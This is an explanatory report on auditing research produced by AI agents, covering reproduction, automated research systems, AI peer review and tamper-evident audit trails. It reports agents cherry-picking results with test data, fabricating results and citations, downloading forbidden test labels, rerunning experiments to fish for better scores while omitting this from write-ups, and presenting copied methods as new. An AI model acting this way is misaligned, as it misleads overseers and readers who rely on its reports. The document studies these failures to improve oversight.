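Reproduction means rerunning an experiment's code on the same data to check for the same result. Replication means testing the same claim with a new experiment, for instance on fresh data. A result is traceable if one can find the run that produced each reported number.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) treats reproduction as a minimal but necessary test of whether AI systems can take part in research. An invented example shows why it is only a minimum. An agent is asked to improve a model that picks out complaints from a shop's emails. The agent's paper reports that accuracy rose from 80% to 83%, and the log shows that it trained the new model eight times, each time with a different random seed (a number that fixes the random choices in training).

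| Model | Accuracy in the paper | Accuracy of every run in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | 80% |
| New | 83% | 78%, 81%, 79%, 83%, 80%, 79%, 80%, 80% |

Anyone who runs the code with the fourth seed will get 83%, so the number is reproducible. It is also traceable to the fourth run. But the eight runs average 80%, the same as the old model, so the improvement is probably luck. A replication with new seeds would probably show this, and so would reading the whole log.

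The more runs an agent does, the bigger the improvement it can find by luck. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of eight runs will typically be about 1.4 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 100 about 2.5. The standard deviation in the table is 1.5 points, so the best of 100 runs would typically score almost 84%, even if the new model were no better than the old one.

### Four faults that a paper can hide

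Dong cites a 2025 study that looked for faults like this in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two automated research systems that take a research task and produce a finished paper. The researchers gave both systems a made-up task, training a model to tell whether a row of coloured shapes obeys a fixed rule. They checked for four faults: a poor choice of benchmark, data leakage, misuse of metrics, and selecting results afterwards.

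To test how the systems choose benchmarks, the researchers offered them 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty. In 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly among the levels, but when the researchers also gave it the best scores so far, the share of easy datasets in its plans rose from 18% to 47%.

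The tests for leakage and selection depend on how machine learning researchers divide their data. A model learns from the training data, researchers compare versions of it on the validation data, and they use the test data once, at the end, to measure the final version. Data leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model before that final measurement. The leakage test uses test data in which 20% or 30% of the examples have been given the wrong label. Even a model that has learned the rule perfectly will be marked wrong on those examples, so without leakage its score should not be much above 80% or 70%, respectively.

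The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in 4 of 20 runs. In such runs the system tended to use a small sample of the supplied data, or data it had generated itself, and the final paper sometimes did not disclose this. Using data this way did not count as leakage under the researchers' definition. Agent Laboratory exceeded the limit once, by one point, after testing on only part of the data.

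To test for metric misuse, the researchers supplied two equally valid accuracy measures and arranged the wrong labels so that one gave a worse score. They found no sign that either system deliberately chose the measure with the better score. Agent Laboratory was influenced by the order of the instructions. When the shape-based measure came first, the system reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether or not it gave the better score. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both measures, but in 16 of 40 runs it reported neither and used a different one.

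The clearest fault was choosing experiments after seeing their test results. The researchers took sets of five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst on every measure, and asked each system to choose one to pursue or report. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A system that ignored the test data would have kept choosing the same experiment. Agent Laboratory chose the original favourite in 78.5% of trials before the reversal and 43.5% after it, while The AI Scientist v2's rate fell from 82% to 31.5%. In 49% of the reversed trials, The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment that was worst on everything except the test data.

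The researchers then tested whether an AI auditor could find these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, and planted the fault by hand where it was rare. The auditor, a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, received a description of what to look for and either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code. In the table, false alarms are the share of fault-free projects that the auditor flagged.

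| Fault | Found, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Found, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selecting results afterwards | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Average | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The auditor's verdict was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, about what chance would give, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. The study did not test logs and code separately, so it can't show which helped more.

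An auditor with these error rates would still be hard to use. If only one project in ten had a given fault and the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the rest, only about 22% of the projects it flagged would have the fault.

The exact rates are also out of date. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, point out that the study covered early systems without modern coding agents, and today's auditors are stronger too. Auditors who see the logs should keep their advantage, because even a much better model can't find a discarded run in a paper that never mentions it. Newer research systems still need these checks. Miyai and colleagues built theirs on Claude Code, and they list hard-to-detect fabricated descriptions among the risks they encountered.

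### The integrity audit of FARS

FARS, a research system from the company Analemma, chooses a hypothesis, plans and runs experiments, and writes a paper without human help. In its first public deployment, it produced 166 papers on AI in 417 hours and kept the plans, code, logs and raw results for each paper. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, recruited volunteers with peer-review experience, who wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers. The reviewers had to check each paper's claims against its code, logs and raw output.

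They recorded an integrity violation in 47 reviews, affecting 39 papers, or 28% of those reviewed. In all, 124 reviews described at least one problem of the kind the audit covered. An AI model sorted these comments into categories, and one review could fall into several.

| Problem | Reviews that described it | Of these, reviews that recorded a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design | 64 | 22 |
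| Contradictions within the paper | 37 | 19 |
| Invented methods or baselines | 22 | 20 |
| Fabricated results | 21 | 16 |
| Invented citations | 16 | 13 |

A baseline is an existing method that researchers compare a new one with. Tang and colleagues give no separate count of mismatches between code and paper, but most would probably fall under invented methods or baselines. The table counts reviews, so a paper with two reviewers may be counted twice in the same row.

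FARS already has safeguards against some of these problems. Before drafting, one agent links each planned claim to the experiments that support it, and the system later checks the paper's numbers against the saved results. The reviewers still found numbers they considered fabricated, which suggests that a research system's own tracing doesn't replace an outside check.

Tang and colleagues conclude that integrity violations are concentrated in the weakest papers. Reviewers recorded a violation in 43.5% of the reviews that gave the lowest rating and in 2% of those that gave a 6, the highest rating any paper received. But each reviewer both audited and rated the paper, and a reviewer who finds a fabricated result will naturally give a low score. The figures therefore don't show that a paper that looks good can be trusted.

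The data can't establish Tang and colleagues' further claim that the audit reliably caught the most serious failures, because nobody knows how many the reviewers missed. The 47 violations were spread over 39 papers, so at most eight papers had violations reported by more than one reviewer. Some papers had only one reviewer, but the small overlap is still a reason to suspect that individual reviewers miss many violations.

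### Planting errors to measure what auditors catch

An experimenter who plants the errors knows how many there are, and so can measure recall. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports two such tests of audit agents, AI systems that search a research project's record and answer questions about it.

DiscoveryAgent is a research system designed to make results easy to trace to code and logs. It works in rounds, each testing one hypothesis. After every step it saves the agents' conversations, the results so far and the running report, and it labels each version of the code with the round and step that produced it. One of its two kinds of audit agent can only read this record. The other can also run code to reproduce a result, but it writes to a separate folder so that nobody confuses its work with the original.

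In the test without human reviewers, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's report on classifying stars and altered 25 to make the results look better. They repeated this with different selections of claims. The auditor was an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect auditor. It scored 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with the report alone. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the score of 0.268 suggests that, without the record, the auditor flagged few of the false claims.

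The same auditor did less well with two other systems, Kosmos and an ordinary coding agent. Both had kept extensive records, but the relevant entries were hard to find. One claim about Kosmos's data was altered to raise the share of stars observed in a certain band of light from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only 3 of 6 audits caught the change, because the data summary pointed to another file for the true value. The coding agent's report warned that the agent had used the same validation data to choose a model and to evaluate it. Queen and colleagues removed this warning, and all three audits missed the omission because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

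The test probably overstates how well auditors would do on real errors. Each planted error made the report disagree with the record, so an auditor could find it by comparing the two. That comparison would miss a mistake in an agent's analysis if the agent reported the outcome faithfully, because the report and the record would agree. Queen and colleagues therefore describe the scores as a measure of finding errors in research records, not of scientific correctness.

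In the other test, eight human reviewers had one hour to find errors in a paper based on an earlier DiscoveryAgent project on predicting the effects of protein mutations. Queen and colleagues had planted errors that misrepresented the results in the code or logs. Four reviewers had the paper and the code. The other four also had the saved record and an audit agent to question about it.

| Average per reviewer | Paper and code | Paper, code, record and audit agent |
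|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Different planted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The four reviewers with the paper and code found an average of 0.25 planted errors, which means that one reviewer found one error and the others found none. The difference between the groups is large, but the groups were very small. The better-equipped group had both the record and the agent, so the test can't separate their effects. This group reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched a planted error. The other 19 may include both real errors that nobody had planted and false alarms.

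Audit agents also found a serious error that nobody had planted. In the protein project, one agent traced some stored predictions to a download of the test data, which DiscoveryAgent's instructions had forbidden, and identified the round in which it happened. The team went back to the end of the fifth round, blocked such downloads and continued from there. Queen and colleagues had to exclude Kosmos from the comparison on this task because it had retrieved the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet.

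### When an agent reruns the experiment

Comparing a paper with its log can't reveal an error that appears in both. For this reason, the number-tracing program in Dong's study missed 25 false results, each either a thousand times too large or off by 5%. Rerunning the experiment's code exposes such errors because it reproduces the correct number. Rerunning missed four of the study's 74 faulty items because their correct values were close to zero and the comparison's default tolerance treated the false values as equal to them.

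Published papers are much harder to rerun than Dong's programs, which were short and came with their inputs. *RECLAIM* (2026) measures how often AI agents can obtain results consistent with those in machine learning papers. Its strongest agent overall, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, succeeded for 41% of papers released with their code, data and trained model. Its success rate fell to 27% when it had to train the model itself, and to 12% when there was no code. The best agent on papers without code, Muse Spark 1.2, succeeded for 15%. This last task is closer to replication as defined here, because the agent writes its own program.

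The researchers had verified that the papers with the highest success rate came with everything needed to reproduce their results, yet every agent still failed on most of them. An agent's failure to reproduce a result is therefore weak evidence that the result is wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 papers report false results, and an agent reproduces none of those and 41% of the other 90. It will fail on 63 papers, of which only 10, or 16%, report false results. A successful reproduction is more informative, provided the agent really ran the experiment.

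*PRBench* (2026) tested agents on reproducing computational results from physics papers. The best agent scored 34% overall, and none reproduced a paper from start to finish. Some agents produced plausible-looking output that they had never computed, so a reproduction may itself need to be traced to a log.

An agent may also steer its results towards the number it expects. The social science benchmark tests this with prompts that prioritize matching the published results over running the supplied code faithfully. It includes only tasks that gave identical results when people ran the code three times, so that flaws in the original code don't count against the agents.

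### From a claim back to its runs

Together, these studies support a five-step procedure for auditing a result.

1. Extract the claims. The auditor lists each number and comparison that the conclusion depends on. For the email model, these are the 83% and the claim that the new model is better. Dong's system makes the writing agent name the file and passage behind every number, and a program checks that they match.
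2. Locate the run. Each number should lead to one version of the code, one set of data, one group of settings and one output. If no such run exists, the claim has no support. The log should come from the software around the agent, because an agent that controls both the work and the record can hide a departure from the plan.
3. Rerun it. Whoever does this should work from the saved code and data, without knowing the reported number.
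4. Compare the results. The auditor should decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable, in view of how much the result varies between seeds and how close it is to zero. The paper's description of the method also has to match the code. Dong cites a test in which the best models found 46.7% of real discrepancies of this kind.
5. Search for discarded runs. The auditor counts every run that addressed the same question, including failed and abandoned ones, and checks whether anyone used the test scores to choose among them.

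The last step would expose the email model, which passes all the others. It also takes less work than most of the others because it needs no new experiments, so an auditor could reasonably do it before rerunning anything.

Rerunning experiments costs more. Repeating the fourth run of the email model requires training one model, while replicating the comparison with eight new seeds per model requires training sixteen. FARS spent about $1,120 per paper on computing and model use. Rerunning all of a typical FARS paper's final experiments once should cost less, since that figure also covers planning and writing, though it excludes the auditor's work. For papers that took weeks of computing, a full rerun may be impractical, and the auditor will have to choose the most important results to rerun.

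Tracing a result to its code and logs can miss errors in the data, because rerunning the code on faulty data reproduces the fault. Dong planted errors in tables of scientific measurements, such as mixed units and duplicated rows. A program written from the tables' documentation caught 92 of 140 faulty tables, an AI auditor caught 65, and the two together caught 112. The AI auditor caught none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows.

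A flawed design that the agent executed faithfully is even harder to detect, because the code, log and paper all match. DiscoveryAgent made such an error in a study of immune cells. To identify paralogs (genes descended from a common ancestral gene), it grouped genes by the first letters of their names. It put all genes starting with "CD" in one family, although many are unrelated, and this undermined that round's conclusion. A perfect reproduction would have produced the same families. A later audit found the error only because it covered the method as well as the numbers.

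In the same project, DiscoveryAgent reported that genes in a certain position in the cell's control network were especially likely to be good drug targets. An audit agent reproduced the analysis and adjusted it for how much scientists had already studied each gene, which DiscoveryAgent had not done. After that adjustment, only the link with small-molecule drugs remained.

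## Judging whether a research claim holds

Although DiscoveryAgent's figures on drug targets were accurate, most of its conclusion did not hold up. Tracing and rerunning an experiment can establish what happened, but someone still has to judge what that means.

Suppose the new model for picking out complaints from a shop's emails really is better this time, averaging 83% over many seeds against the old model's 80%. A paper about it could still fail in four ways. The comparison may be unfair if the new model trained on twice as many emails. The conclusion may not follow if the paper claims that the method works for complaints in general but the experiment covered only one shop. Somebody else may have published the method years ago. And the result may not matter if the shop gets ten emails a day and its staff read them all anyway.

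### How far a program can judge

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks the signals that AI systems use to check their work. Formal verifiers such as proof checkers come first, and a model's own opinion of its work comes last. The table ranks the four judgements in a similar way, starting with the easiest to automate.

| What has to hold | What programs and models can do | What still needs a person |
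|---|---|---|
| The comparison is fair | Give both methods the same data, computing time and tuning, then rerun them | Choosing which rival method is worth beating |
| The conclusion follows | Check a formal proof, or point out claims that go beyond the experiments | Deciding which gaps are fatal |
| The result is new | Search the literature for close matches | Recognising an old idea under a new name |
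| The result matters | Predict what reviewers will like | Deciding what a field needs to know |

Chen and colleagues point out that their ranking doesn't help decide what deserves evaluation. Some evidence suggests that models are weak in the last two rows. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which AI reviewers concentrated on technical validity and paid less attention to novelty than human experts did. It also cites a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, in which people were more likely to select proposals that human raters had found novel, but GPT-4o, now an old model, was not.

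### Two research questions, two rejections

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked authors of those papers to grade the results as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

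One question was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about building a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate GPU credits and full internet access. It could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and to three outside reviewing tools.

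The agents did all of the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty GPU servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. People fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. The authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
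| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Both agents began with sensible hypotheses, close to the authors' own first ideas, but tested them on small sets of synthetic or hand-picked data and quickly gave up on them. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent tried several signals, all of which failed, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap". The agent had supplied code to reproduce every result, so the numbers may all have been right.

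An AI reviewer had already made the same objection, noting that failure with six hand-designed statistics does not show that nothing would work. Across fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to redesign the experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

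This suggests that models can spot weak research before they can fix it. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this. They also note that the graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two questions are a very small sample. The researchers repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software and saw most of the same failures, although this agent did find a dataset with real shifts.

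### Gains that shrank on inspection

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI asked two models working as agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method of post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a large body of text. It compared their results with SDPO, a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each model got 3,000 hours of GPU time and was scored on how much of SDPO's gain over a strong existing method it could match.

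On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the gain. But its method made training much slower, and some of its score came from changes outside the task. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and excluded those changes, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The agents' write-ups gave a different impression. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, as with the email model's eight seeds. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measures. Sol's write-up omitted its reruns. Both agents also presented their methods as new and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would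 have to check all such research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant reward hacking. Their agents dropped attractive claims and reported negative results, as did Sol in the repeated experiment. Sol was candid in this study but misleading in Epoch AI's. One possible reason is that Epoch AI's task had a number to beat, and rerunning could improve the agent's result. With so few runs, this is only a guess, but it is a reason to be more suspicious of reported gains than of reported failures.

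Newer models came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, and they had probably seen SDPO in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model with a method based on a partial copy of SDPO, without mentioning this. A reader without access to its working could easily have mistaken the method for a discovery. No model matched the original, even when Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the paper.

### AI reviewers at conferences

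Scientists have long used peer review, in which other researchers read a paper and recommend whether to publish it. The AI conference AAAI received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and ran the first full-scale trial of AI review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI system examined a paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate stages, and could run code and search the web. It then criticised and revised its own draft. It produced the full set of reviews in less than a day, at under $1 each.

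Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses. On average, they rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The widest gap was for finding technical errors, where the AI reviews scored 0.67 higher on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a person would have had difficulty catching, 49% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught, and only 14% said it changed their view of the paper.

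These are opinions, and people knew which reviews came from the AI. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, perhaps partly because the AI gave no score and so could not recommend rejecting their work.

Results are worse when an AI reviewer has to decide whether to accept a paper. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested a reviewer called SAR on papers submitted to the 2025 ICLR conference. SAR recommended accepting 76% of the papers that the conference had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected. ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions. Out of 100 submissions, SAR would accept about 24 of the 32 that ICLR accepts and 35 of the 68 that it rejects, so only 41% of the papers SAR accepted would also be accepted by ICLR.

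Human decisions are a noisy standard, though. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. If both committees accept equally many papers, the second accepts about half of the papers the first accepted and one in six of those it rejected. That is a ratio of three to one, compared with about one and a half to one for SAR. The conferences differ and SAR had no acceptance quota, but a second human committee seems to predict a conference's decisions much better than SAR does.

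SAR accepted a smaller share of papers by AI agents: 41% of those by Claude Code, 22% of those by FARS and 13% of those by Codex.

AI reviewers can also accept fabricated research. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave AI reviewers papers that reported experiments nobody had run. The reviewers accepted between 32% and 82% of them, depending on the type of paper and the acceptance threshold, and often gave passing scores even after raising integrity concerns. The reviewers were 2025 models and saw only the papers, not the logs and code that help auditors so much. Jiang and colleagues recommend accepting a paper with an unresolved integrity concern only if a senior reviewer overrides the flag.

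Many reviewers already use AI outside official trials. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an analysis by the company Pangram Labs, which flagged 21% of 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated.

### When research and review adapt to each other

Authors learn what reviewers reward, and reviewers adjust to what authors send them. Liu and colleagues built a mathematical model of this. Authors choose between exploratory research and safe work aimed at acceptance. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and a quick judgement based on outward signs of quality. Let x be the share of authors who play safe, and y the share of reviews that are quick. The model's two central equations have the following form, here with invented numbers:

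author's gain from playing safe = −2 + 5y

reviewer's gain from a quick review = −3 + 5x

If every review is careful, an author loses 2 points by playing safe. Playing safe becomes worthwhile once more than 40% of reviews are quick. Quick reviewing becomes worthwhile once more than 60% of authors play safe, because safe papers take little effort to produce and add to reviewers' workload.

If 30% of authors play safe and 20% of reviews are quick, both gains are negative, so both habits die out. If the shares are 80% and 60%, both gains are positive, so the habits spread to everyone. The same rules can therefore lead to two stable outcomes, depending on where a field starts. If only one share is above its threshold, the outcome also depends on how fast each group adapts.

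In the bad outcome, a conference still publishes plenty of papers and each participant acts sensibly, but the papers are worth less to science. A small reform, such as cutting the share of quick reviews from 60% to 50%, fails because participants still do better by playing safe, so the field returns to the bad outcome. A larger reform, such as careful audits and rewards for good reviewing, can have a lasting effect even if it is temporary, as long as it moves the field past the boundary between the two outcomes.

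Liu and colleagues used illustrative numbers and don't claim to forecast what any conference will do. The most important thing to measure would be whether papers that are easy to produce really lead reviewers to make quick judgements. More reviewers, or claims that are easier to verify, would weaken that effect, and without it the bad outcome might not be stable.

### When the reference answer is wrong

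A research claim is easier to judge when an expert already has the answer, but the expert can be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The test asked for numerical answers that nobody could guess and compared them with the experts' own. GPT-6 Astra, working alone with internet access, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3.

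Chandra and colleagues initially gave Astra a lower score because they had marked several more of its answers wrong. They then consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, and the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once they corrected these, Astra's answers to those problems all turned out to be right.

Suppose the physicists had made three such errors. Astra would have disagreed with them four times and scored 92% instead of 98%, although three of the four disagreements would have been the physicists' fault. The more accurate an agent is, the more likely it is that a mismatch comes from an error in the reference answer. Graders should therefore recheck mismatches before counting them as failures. They should also check a random sample of the matches, because rechecking mismatches alone can only raise the agent's score and will never reveal a problem where the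 agent and the expert made the same mistake.

Astra's score is hard to reconcile with the two rejected papers unless calculation is only a small part of research. Chandra and colleagues argue that it is, because before calculating anything, a physicist has to build a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into a definite problem. If the problem proves too hard, a good researcher finds a simpler one that is still interesting. In their experience, agents are poor at this, though the team has not measured it. Kirgis and colleagues saw something similar when their agents' hypotheses failed and the agents replaced them with narrower, duller ones.

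### When nobody has the answer

A new claim has no reference answer to compare with. One option is independent rederivation, in which several people or agents work out the result without seeing one another's answers. If they all arrive at the same number, and they couldn't have guessed it, they have probably all done the calculation correctly. Disagreement can also reveal mistakes, as when Astra's different answers exposed the physicists' errors.

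The main objection to rederivation is that separate agents can make the same mistake. On one of the physics problems, about black holes, three of the five agents working without the internet calculated lengths where the problem required areas. With internet access, two agents found a relevant paper and copied its formulas for five dimensions, although the problem had four. A majority vote could have selected the wrong method. Rederivation is more convincing when agents use different methods, for instance when one solves the equations and another simulates the system.

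Researchers can also test a claim by recording a prediction before the data exist. For example, the email model's developer could predict that it will beat the old one by at least two points on next month's emails. Nobody can select a lucky run on emails that haven't arrived yet. Kirgis and colleagues recorded predictions from twelve coauthors before sharing any results. The coauthors gave a median chance of 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents overcame all but one of the technical obstacles. Without the recorded predictions, people could easily have believed afterwards that everyone had known the engineering would go well.

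Testing a prediction takes time, and some claims lead to no predictions that anyone can test soon. A correct prediction also supports a claim only if rival explanations would have led to a different one. Suppose a shop predicts that its new model will do better on next month's emails than the old model did on earlier ones. If next month's emails happen to be easier, both models will do better on them, so the shop would have to test the old model on them too.

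In a structured debate, two models argue opposite sides before a judge, who may know less than either of them. In the original email example, one model would defend the rise from 80% to 83%, and the other would point to the seven runs left out of the paper. The judge would only have to check those runs in the log, which takes far less time than auditing the project.

Critics of debate object that a judge may reward the better speaker. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which rewording papers, without changing their content, changed the scores that AI reviewers gave them. Debate also can't reveal a flaw that neither side has noticed. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), an economist asked several models to check four published papers, each with an error that the economist had helped to find or correct. No model found a true error without substantial human guidance, and every model began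 by endorsing the faulty proof in a 1985 paper by Tirole. Ordering one model to attack the proof would have kept it from simply agreeing, but it would still have had to find the faulty step.

The remaining option is expert judgement. The same economist argues that a competent person working with a leading model can do better than peer review does now. This is plausible, since the expert can suspect where a problem lies and the model can work through the details, but four papers are thin evidence. Experts also disagree, as the NeurIPS committees did, and make mistakes, as the physicists did. Thoroughly reviewing one agent's paper also takes an expert days, which is why Kirgis and colleagues could study only two.

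## Audit trails and what they can prove

An expert who doubts a research result and an engineer looking for the cause of a double payment both have to find out what the agent did. The agent's session may have ended weeks earlier, and a new session with the same model may take different steps, so the audit trail is often the only evidence left. Its value depends on what it contains and whether anyone could have changed it.

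### What the record has to contain

For the shop's pull request, a sufficient record would contain eight items.

| Item | Entry for the shop's change | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The employee's message about the missing day | Whether the agent did what she asked |
| Model version | The model and agent software, with version numbers | Which other changes came from the same version |
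| Inputs | Every file the agent read | The agent never opened the old script |
| Tool calls | Each command with its parameters | The agent searched for "report" but not for "payment" |
| Outputs | What each command returned | Whether the agent ignored a warning |
| Tests run | Names, results and the code version tested | Nobody tested the payment file |
| Approvals | The engineer, the time and the exact version approved | Whether the code changed after approval |
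| Resulting changes | The two lines, the merge and that night's release | Which reports the new code produced |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar list for each action an agent takes. The recorder stores the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran, so an investigator can tell whether the model or the software around it was at fault. It also stores which automatic safety rules checked the action and whether the agent was working on a test system or the live one. When one agent gives a job to another, the second agent's entry points back to the request in the first agent's log.

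A log is much easier to search when it stores information in separate fields. In a simulated incident, a text search for the safety check on a harmful action returned 79 entries, one of them relevant, while a search on the matching field returned only that entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted the incident and wrote the queries themselves, so a real investigator would probably see a smaller difference.

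The agent approvals recorded under Manji's name at Bashi AI showed that the approval field needs more than a name. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a digital signature, which a program computes from a document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that document, which ties an approval to one version of a change. But if the agent can use the secret key, the signature proves no more than the click did, so the key must be kept where the agent can't use it, for instance on a device that the approver must touch.

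### Logs, graphs, explanations and attestations

People use "audit trail" for several kinds of record, which support different conclusions.

| Record | What it is | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Log | A list of events in order of time | The agent ran the tests at 14:02 and the engineer approved at 14:09 |
| Provenance graph | A map of the data, steps and people behind each result | The payment file comes from the sales report and the old script |
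| Explanation | A statement of why something happened | The agent writes that the report stopped counting a day early |
| Attestation | A signed statement by an identified party | The test server signs that this version passed every test |

The shop had a good log but no provenance graph. With a graph, the engineer could have looked up what feeds the payment file before approving the change and found the old script. An attestation wouldn't have helped, because the test server's statement would have been true. An attestation establishes who vouches for a fact, but the reader still has to decide whether to trust that party and whether the fact is the relevant one.

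### Following a claim back to its data

The web standards body W3C publishes PROV, a widely used format for provenance graphs. It has three basic elements: entities, such as data and documents; activities, which use entities and generate new ones; and agents, the people or programs responsible. The table shows a small example, the email model with the lucky 83%. Each row is one activity.

| Activity | Used | Generated | Responsible |
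|---|---|---|---|
| Training run 4 | Email dataset, code version 12 | Accuracy of 83% | Coding agent |
| Plotting | Accuracy of 83%, old model's 80% | Bar chart | Coding agent |
| Drafting | Bar chart | Claim that the new model is better | Writing agent |

An auditor can trace the claim back through the drafting, the chart and the plotting to the fourth run and its data. If somebody finds an error in the email dataset, the auditor can trace forward to everything that depends on it, which also helps to find what needs undoing.

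Even a complete graph can mislead an auditor who only traces back from the claim, because that path never reaches the seven discarded runs, which nothing in the paper used. To find them, the auditor has to trace back to the dataset and then forward to everything else that used it.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the PROV format to AI agents by adding prompts, responses, tool uses and model calls, and linking them to the ordinary data and programs around them. The paper applies this to an automated process for 3D-printing metal parts that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States is developing. After each layer, sensors send data to a physics model, which predicts the results of several possible settings, and another program scores them. An AI agent then chooses a setting for the next layer. Because the agent also considers its previous decision, one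 mistake can affect thousands of later layers.

An engineer can use the graph to trace any decision back to the sensor data behind it, or to retrieve the options, prompt and model response for a surprising choice. The engineer can also trace a faulty decision forward to the later steps that used it. Since each decision feeds the next, that search returns every layer printed afterwards. The mistake could have affected any of these layers, so someone still has to inspect the metal to find out which ones it did. Souza and colleagues ran these queries on an imitation of the planned workflow and didn't measure how often they lead to the true cause of a fault.

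### A hash chain with three entries

An investigator also needs to know whether anyone has altered the log. The usual safeguard is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code called a hash (32 bytes for SHA-256, a common choice). The same text always gives the same hash, a slightly different text gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

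In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers that entry's text and the previous entry's hash. The hashes in this example are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash of text and previous hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opens pull request | 0000 | 9f3c |
| 2 | Three tests fail | 9f3c | 41d7 |
| 3 | Engineer approves anyway | 41d7 | c08a |

If somebody changes entry 2 to "All tests pass", the new text and entry 1's hash, 9f3c, together give a different hash, say b652. Entry 3 still contains entry 2's original hash, 41d7, so a program that checks the chain finds a mismatch. To hide the edit, the forger has to put b652 into entry 3, which changes entry 3's own hash, and then update every later entry in the same way.

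Someone who controls the whole file can do that in moments and still have a valid chain. Deleting the last entries is even easier. If someone deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain, because entry 2 doesn't show that another entry followed.

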